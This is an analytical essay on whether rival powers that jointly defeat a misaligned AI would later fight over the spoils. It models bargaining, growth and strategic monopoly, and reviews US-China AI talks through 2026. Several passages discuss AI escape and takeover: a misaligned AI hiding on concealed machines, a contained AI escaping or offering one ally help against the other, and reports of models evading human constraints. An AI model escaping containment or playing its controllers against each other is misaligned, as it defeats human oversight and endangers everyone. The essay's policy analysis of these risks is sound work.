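Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that AI far more capable than humans could make the world so rich that a small share of its wealth would satisfy many wants. If the world economy doubled about six times, to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A state that became rich enough could give the whole world an excellent quality of life for 0.1% of its output.

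They add that a limited amount of power is enough for most people, as is a limited amount of wealth. Most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives. An ally with these preferences would have little reason to risk a comfortable half of the spoils for a chance at everything.

The example below shows how much an ally's willingness to fight over the spoils depends on what it wants. Suppose A and B can either split the spoils evenly or fight a war that destroys a fifth of them. The winner takes the rest, and the loser is left with what it has today. The table shows how likely A must be to win before it prefers war. An ally with satiable wants gains equally from each tenfold increase in its resources, while an insatiable one values every extra unit as much as the last.

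| Each ally's half of the spoils, compared with what it has today | A's wants are satiable | A's wants are insatiable | A cares only about having more than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 94% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 million times | 97% | 62.5% | 50% |

Larger spoils make the satiable ally more cautious but have almost no effect on the others. An ally that cares only about rank will ignore the damage a war would do if it expects to finish ahead.

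Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to expect insatiable wants. Once people have all the comfort they can use, they will spend additional wealth on whatever they still want more of, which might be doing good, or might be owning more galaxies or building larger monuments than a rival. Great wealth has not made today's billionaires especially generous. Each year they could earn about $800 billion from their fortunes, but they give away about $50 billion.

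Rivals who always want more might still reach a deal. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that rivals with different values may expect to gain more from compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. For example, one group might want a pleasant life in the Milky Way while another wants as many galaxies as possible and doesn't care which. If the first group kept the Milky Way and the second took the rest, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

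Allies could also pool their resources to produce something they all value. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people value a shared good only a thousandth as much as a private one, but pooling gets them a million times as much of it, so each ends up a thousand times better off. This works much less well for two equal powers, because pooling could at most double the amount of the shared good that each gets. Each would benefit only if it valued the shared good more than half as much as its private good.

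Bargains are hardest when both sides care about the same thing but want incompatible outcomes. If the United States and China both wanted to write the rules for AI, neither could compensate the other by giving up something it cared less about. Large spoils would therefore probably reduce quarrels over wealth more than those over who was in charge. An insecure government of the kind Waltz described might also want more power no matter how rich it became.

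### Sharing wealth and sharing dominance

The allies could divide chips and energy in any proportion. They could share the defeated AI's discoveries even more easily, because each could have a complete copy. But a weapon design gives one ally an advantage over another only while the other lacks it.

The hardest thing to share would be a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others without disabling their nuclear deterrents, for instance with a cyberweapon that could wreck a whole country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also find every missile submarine or shoot down every missile, which would leave its rivals at its mercy.

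Two allies can't divide a strategic monopoly between them, since it would give one of them dominance over the other. They could agree that neither will seek one, or they could jointly control the system that would provide it. Such a system might act only when both governments approved. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a way to make a standoff between AI powers more stable. But an ally that found a way around its partner's veto would gain the whole monopoly at once.

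Giving a rival an off-switch is also a concession that can itself shift power, as ceding the Golan Heights would. Goldstein makes this point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* about an AI that lets humans switch it off. If ally A let ally B switch off A's best AI systems, A would have less power to resist B's next demand.

The allies would also need a limit that both could recognise. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies can keep a war limited by stopping at conspicuous boundaries. A coastline works well because crossing it plainly breaks the limit, while a line on open ground can be pushed forward a little at a time. Goldstein worries that AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory to provide such boundaries. Human allies would still have all of these, which might help them limit a war with each other. A cap on computing, however, has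 no obvious boundary, because a limit of one million chips is no more natural than a limit of 1.1 million. A ban on all new training of powerful models might therefore be easier to maintain.

### If nobody could reopen the settlement

A victor that could permanently set the postwar order would have less reason to keep its promises, because its partner would never get another chance to punish it for breaking them.

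*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several reasons why a regime backed by advanced AI might last. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign power could overthrow it.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country produces 90% of the world's output because its technology is ahead. Forethought expects such a lead to fade eventually, because technology has limits and other countries would catch up once the leader reached them. But if the leader claimed the solar system's resources while it was still ahead, the others would catch up too late to claim any. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars.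 Collecting most of their resources would take an extremely long time, but a government that expected its leaders to live for thousands of years might care about them.

It is unclear whether reaching space first would give a country a much larger share of the resources there than its share of world output. Forethought notes that a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw the danger and joined the race. One commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that the first to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps within 10 to 35 years, unless earlier AI had already settled the matter. Another was unsure whether settling the solar system inherently favoured the first to arrive.

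On a much smaller scale, the United States and China are already competing for the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice. The Belfer Center's *New space race* argues that the first country to reach such a place can gain influence over who may use it later.

An agreement between the allies could also be made permanent if AI enforced it through a lasting institution like the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Forethought similarly suggests that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. The dangerous period would then last from the misaligned AI's defeat until the contract took effect, because either ally might still become strong enough to impose its own terms.

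### The date when an even split stops being credible

How long that period could safely last depends on how fast the balance of power shifts. Suppose A and B defeat the AI on 1 January 2030 and promise to split the spoils evenly. A has 60% of their combined strength and B has 40%. Each side's chance of winning a war against the other equals its share, and its strength grows at the same rate as its economy.

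As in the earlier example based on Powell's model, A compares its promised half with what it expects from war. If *p* is its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the spoils that a war would destroy, it prefers war when

*p*(1 − *d*) > 1/2.

If a war would destroy a fifth of the spoils, A needs a chance of more than 62.5%. On the day of victory it has only 60%, so it expects 48% of the spoils from fighting and keeps its promise to accept 50%. If A's economy then grows at a yearly rate *g* and B's at a lower rate *h*, the promise stops being credible after

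ln(10/9) / ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)] years.

The 10/9 is the factor by which the ratio of A's strength to B's must grow, from 60:40 to 62.5:37.5. The table gives the resulting dates, and also the dates for a war that would destroy two fifths of the spoils.

| Yearly growth of A and B | If war destroys 20% | If war destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | October 2040 | 2153 |
| 30% and 20% | April 2031 | January 2045 |
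| 100% and 50% | May 2030 | March 2034 |

At ordinary growth rates, the allies would have more than ten years to negotiate a better arrangement, even in the less destructive case. If A's economy doubled every year while B's grew by 50%, the allies would have less than five months. If a war would destroy less than a sixth of the spoils, the even split would never be credible, because A would prefer to fight from the first day. If a war would destroy at least half of the spoils, A would never gain by fighting, even if A were certain to win.

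These dates mark when A could gain from a war, but a war might not start then, because A might demand a larger share instead and B might agree. Goldstein cites an argument by Fearon that rational states may be able to keep bargaining if power shifts smoothly. The allies could then revise the split every few months. But B's share would keep shrinking, and if A were certain to win a war, B could keep only the 20% that the war would destroy.

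B's only remaining protection would be the damage a war could do. A decisive strategic advantage would threaten that protection too, because a state that could disable its rival's weapons first could win without destroying much.

### Whether a small lead would grow

The example assumes that A grows faster than B. Forethought gives a reason why A might do so merely because it is larger. Today, more output doesn't automatically produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they produce more output in turn. Growth might then speed up as the economy expands. The essay illustrates this with the equation

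*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country.

If A starts at 60 and B at 40, and *k* is 0.0005, A at first grows by 3% a year and B by 2%. After eight years and four months, A has reached 80 and B has reached 48. A then has 62.5% of the total, so the even split is no longer credible. By then, A is growing by 4% a year and B by 2.4%. If *k* is ten times as large, the same shift takes ten months. Output eventually becomes infinite under this equation, so the equation can describe only a limited period.

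With more than two countries, trade makes it harder for a leader to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all countries had the same technology, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else in this way. Forethought finds it plausible that a leader in AI would reach that level. If the United States gained as much from AI as Britain did from the Industrial Revolution, it would produce about 70% of world output.

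The strongest objection is that other countries can copy the leader. Imitating a technology usually takes less effort than discovering it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. Even if American AI systems designed the best new robots, factories in countries such as Germany might build many of them, and the knowledge would spread. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

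A commenter on the forum version (*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*) expected copying to become much harder. If AI systems did all the secret research, no human researchers would know the secrets, and no human spies could join the team. Then even a small country with a long enough head start might outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

If the allies shared their best defensive models during the war, they would already have done some of this copying by the time they won. A small lead would then be less likely to grow, and an even split could stay credible for longer.

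Fear of setting a precedent might restrain a group of victors. A Forethought essay gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. According to the essay, this fear would probably not be enough, partly because members of a group with a shared ideology might trust one another not to split. The United States and China do not share an ideology, so they would lack this reason for trust. An alliance of two powers has no smaller majority that could break away, and the larger partner could outgrow the other.

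### If the AI is contained but not destroyed

Some evidence from past coalitions suggests that an enemy that might recover can discourage the victors from fighting each other. In the example with growth rates of 30% and 20%, if a war between A and B would also give the AI a 10% chance of escaping and taking everything, A would need a 69% chance of winning before it preferred war. It would reach that point in March 2035 instead of April 2031. If the chance of escape were 25%, A would not prefer war until January 2045.

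The allies would also share the task of keeping the captive AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that states have a common interest in keeping advanced chips from such groups, much as they do with uranium. A captive AI would be at least as dangerous in their hands. If both allies inspected the places that might hold copies of it, each would learn more about what the other was building.

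Leaders who had just fought a misaligned AI might fear their own AI systems more. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI to seize it if they think the AI might turn on them. That fear could deter a victor from seizing power this way even after the allies had destroyed every copy of the enemy AI.

The contained AI would also be one of the spoils. If one ally, A, held the only surviving copy, the other, B, would have to trust A not to study it for weapons. Deleting the copy would remove both the prize and much of the fear that kept them together. While it existed, the AI might also offer one of them help against the other. Even if containment worked perfectly, the fear of an escape would probably do less to keep the allies together over time, because each quiet year would make an escape seem less likely while A continued to grow.

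### Whether rival controllers of aligned AI would fight

The 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts disaster even if every powerful AI obeys its human controllers. The argument runs as follows:

- People who build the first human-level AI will probably make it follow their orders.
- They may not dare to stop everyone else from building one, so such systems will spread.
- Each system will be able to improve itself. Its controller could order it to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and develop new weapons.
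- Whoever does this first will probably win, so sooner or later someone will attack.

The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to a mutual attack. After discussion with readers, the author added that the first people to control such an AI would probably try to stop others from getting one, even at great risk.

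One reply is that the controllers, like competitors in the AI race, might not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a different game. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the only side fighting without limits got more than 0.4, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. So the dispute depends partly on whether the controllers' wants can be fully satisfied.

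The essay's warning is more convincing when many people control such systems, because one ruthless controller could start the war. Suppose each controller has a 5% chance of ordering an attack in a given decade. The chance of at least one attack is then about 10% with two controllers, 37% with nine (the number of nuclear-armed states today) and 92% with 50. According to the essay, a handful of governments might coexist for a while, though not indefinitely, and there is some hope that a small group could act together to stop the spread of these systems and share the benefits widely. Two powers that had just beaten a misaligned AI together would be better placed than most to do this.

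Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason why no one might reach the point of attacking. They argue that states would sabotage any rival that came close to a strategic monopoly, because that rival would threaten them whether it controlled its AI or lost control of it. The other states could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling and power, and finally use missiles. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

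This deterrent works only if rivals can find a dangerous project and disrupt it in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says both are likely as long as training the most advanced models requires many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change. The allies might be unusually good at finding each other's projects, since they would have searched each other's networks for the misaligned AI. But if that AI had survived for months on hidden machines, both allies would also have learned that a powerful system can hide.

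Sabotage would also be harder to interpret after a war against a misaligned AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger attack. An ally whose training run failed would have to work out whether its partner had sabotaged the run, the software had a fault, or the AI had returned.

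## How rival powers have handled shared AI danger so far

The United States and China have discussed the danger of a misaligned AI since 2023 while competing to build the most powerful systems, but they have never had to fight one together. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. Neither has publicly promised the other to slow down. Expected competition over AI's gains is one of several possible explanations for why they have not agreed to more.

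### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China made their first common statement in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, England. They and 26 other countries signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Later that month Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

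In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, the United States refused to sign a declaration that China signed at an AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". But the declaration was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, so signing it would have done little to prevent a misaligned AI.

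Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials valued the talks because they could help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Rivalry can therefore motivate talks, but it also gives each side a reason to reveal little. Students in the Shanghai tournament likewise gave less help when their partner could use it against them.

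The most practical agreement came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had already met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats. The US and China then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

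*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American text has "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, where the Chinese one has "AI".

Neither text explains what counts as an incident. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a warning and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

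These details matter because a government that reports its own model's escape also reveals a weakness to its main competitor. Under Fearon's model, the vagueness may mean that neither side expects to enforce anything more precise. The simpler explanation is that the channel was new and officials had not yet worked out the rules.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and added that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

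The Chinese account of the meeting is different. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a state media report, says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on minimum guardrails but gives no details. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

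Bessent's remark suggests why the two governments could agree to keep a human involved in military decisions. That promise requires neither government to reveal secrets, give up chips or delay models. Harder measures against a misaligned AI, such as switching off data centres or sharing lists of compromised networks, would require such sacrifices.

### Warnings about the danger and plans to win

Some Chinese warnings have become blunt. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

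A month earlier, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a news report on AsiaOne, the draft would cover running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It would also exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

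Trump's public statements about AI have mostly been about winning. He has repeatedly said the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

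By early November, Trump had softened a little. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In Shenzhen, he still opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get, even with a licence, was the H200, a step below the company's best. On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to restrict China's access to chips in data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. He thought it was probably many years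 behind.

The American and Chinese governments each present their controls at least partly as protection. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Each government also sees the other's conduct as an attempt to win. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China has accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". These accusations can make safety work harder. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust as an obstacle to the alert system, though the experts it cites still see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crises.

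If a misaligned AI escaped, both sets of controls could slow a joint response. A Chinese company might need permission under the draft rules before running its best model in American data centres to hunt the AI. American rules could keep China from quickly replacing chips it had switched off. The governments could waive the rules in an emergency, but each would then be giving its rival what it had tried to withhold.

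### An accord among competing companies

Rival companies have accepted some common duties. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX were parties to the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with the White House. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

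Since all six companies have the same duties, none falls far behind the others by complying. An auditor can also examine a company's controls without passing its secrets to a competitor. But safety teams and audits alone do not limit the power of the models a company builds, or require it to help a rival whose model has escaped. The companies still compete for customers, researchers and chips, and to build the most capable systems first.

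The accord is only a loose guide to what states might do. All six companies are American, and they made their commitments to a government that can investigate them and pass laws if they break their word. The United States and China have no such authority above them.

### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

A government might refuse to work with its rival on AI danger for at least three reasons. It might want to avoid losing ground in the present competition, doubt that the danger is real, or fear the order that would follow once the danger had passed. Only the third reason comes from expecting rivalry after victory.

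A simple example illustrates why an outsider can't easily tell these reasons apart. Suppose a joint safety measure would be worth 100 to a government if the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability the government gives to that, *N* what it would lose to its rival now, and *L* what it would lose to its rival after the danger has passed. It accepts the measure when

100*p* > *N* + *L*.

The last column of the table shows what the government would do if it had a guarantee that removed *L* completely.

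| | *p* | *N* | *L* | Decision | Decision with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 10 | 10 | Accept | Accept |
| It doubts the danger | 5% | 10 | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| It would lose much now | 50% | 60 | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| It would lose much afterwards | 50% | 10 | 60 | Refuse | Accept |

The same measure fails in three of the four cases, and each time the government could truthfully say it wanted to protect its lead. Real governments may also have all three reasons at once.

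Trump's conduct fits at least two of them. He refuses measures that he thinks would help China, but *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If he considers the danger small, he could refuse such measures without considering what would follow it. His remark about guardrails shows that he would accept some loss for safety, but he did not say whether he feared being behind China now or later.

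The timing of chip controls makes the motive for them a little easier to interpret. The United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley declaration. Officials at the time cited military uses and keeping a technological lead. Fear of who would dominate after a joint victory over a misaligned AI is very unlikely to have been their main motive, though it could be a reason for keeping the controls now.

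China's behaviour is equally ambiguous. The essay in the party journal *Qiushi* suggests that at least some people in the party take the danger seriously. But we can't infer from it how much Xi would give up to reduce the danger, and warnings about AI can also serve China's interests if they lead the United States to slow down.

Cooperation is also hard to interpret. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes two leaders who wanted to preserve a fragile truce and also had tariffs and farm exports to settle. An AI agreement that required little of either side would have suited them even if neither was worried about losing control of AI.

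Weak cooperation today is also little evidence of how rivals would act in an emergency. Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance against Germany in the summer of 1939, but signed an agreement within three weeks of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. A misaligned AI might leave rivals less time to reach an agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before the first crisis, which seems sensible whatever the reason they cooperate so little now.

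### What would reveal fear of the aftermath

To show fear of the aftermath specifically, a document would have to record that officials accepted the danger as real and expected a particular joint measure to reduce it, but rejected the measure because of the position it would leave their country in once the danger was over. A memo opposing the sharing of a detection tool because China would be too strong after the AI's defeat would meet this standard, but a speech about staying ahead of China would not.

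A government's choice could be just as revealing. In the table, only a government that fears the aftermath changes its mind when it gets a guarantee about the aftermath. The best evidence of that fear would therefore be a government that refused to cooperate, then accepted after a rival made a believable promise, perhaps to share the gains from AI, while everything else stayed the same. The agreements announced in September and November 2026 contain no such promise, so they don't provide this evidence.

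A government's choice between measures that would hurt it equally now but differently later would also be revealing. Suppose it agreed to switch off its infected data centres for a year but refused to destroy them, even though destroying them would work better against the AI. It would seem to be thinking about the period after victory. It might also want to avoid paying for new chips, but that would not explain the refusal if its partner had offered to replace them.

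Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has come closer to this reasoning than Trump or Xi has in the statements described here. In a September 2026 essay, he called for slower AI development for safety reasons, so he plainly believes the danger is real. According to ABC News, he also wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and slow China's progress. But he thought pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities".

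Someone who accepts the danger and still wants a lead over China, whose help he needs, could be worried about the order that follows victory over a misaligned AI. He could just as well be worried about what China would do with powerful AI before then, or think that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and he does not make American policy. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

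None of these statements or decisions singles out fear of the aftermath. This is only weak evidence that the fear is absent, because governments seldom publish such reasoning while it still matters. The wartime American officials who worried about postwar Soviet power, for example, wrote for one another, not for the public.
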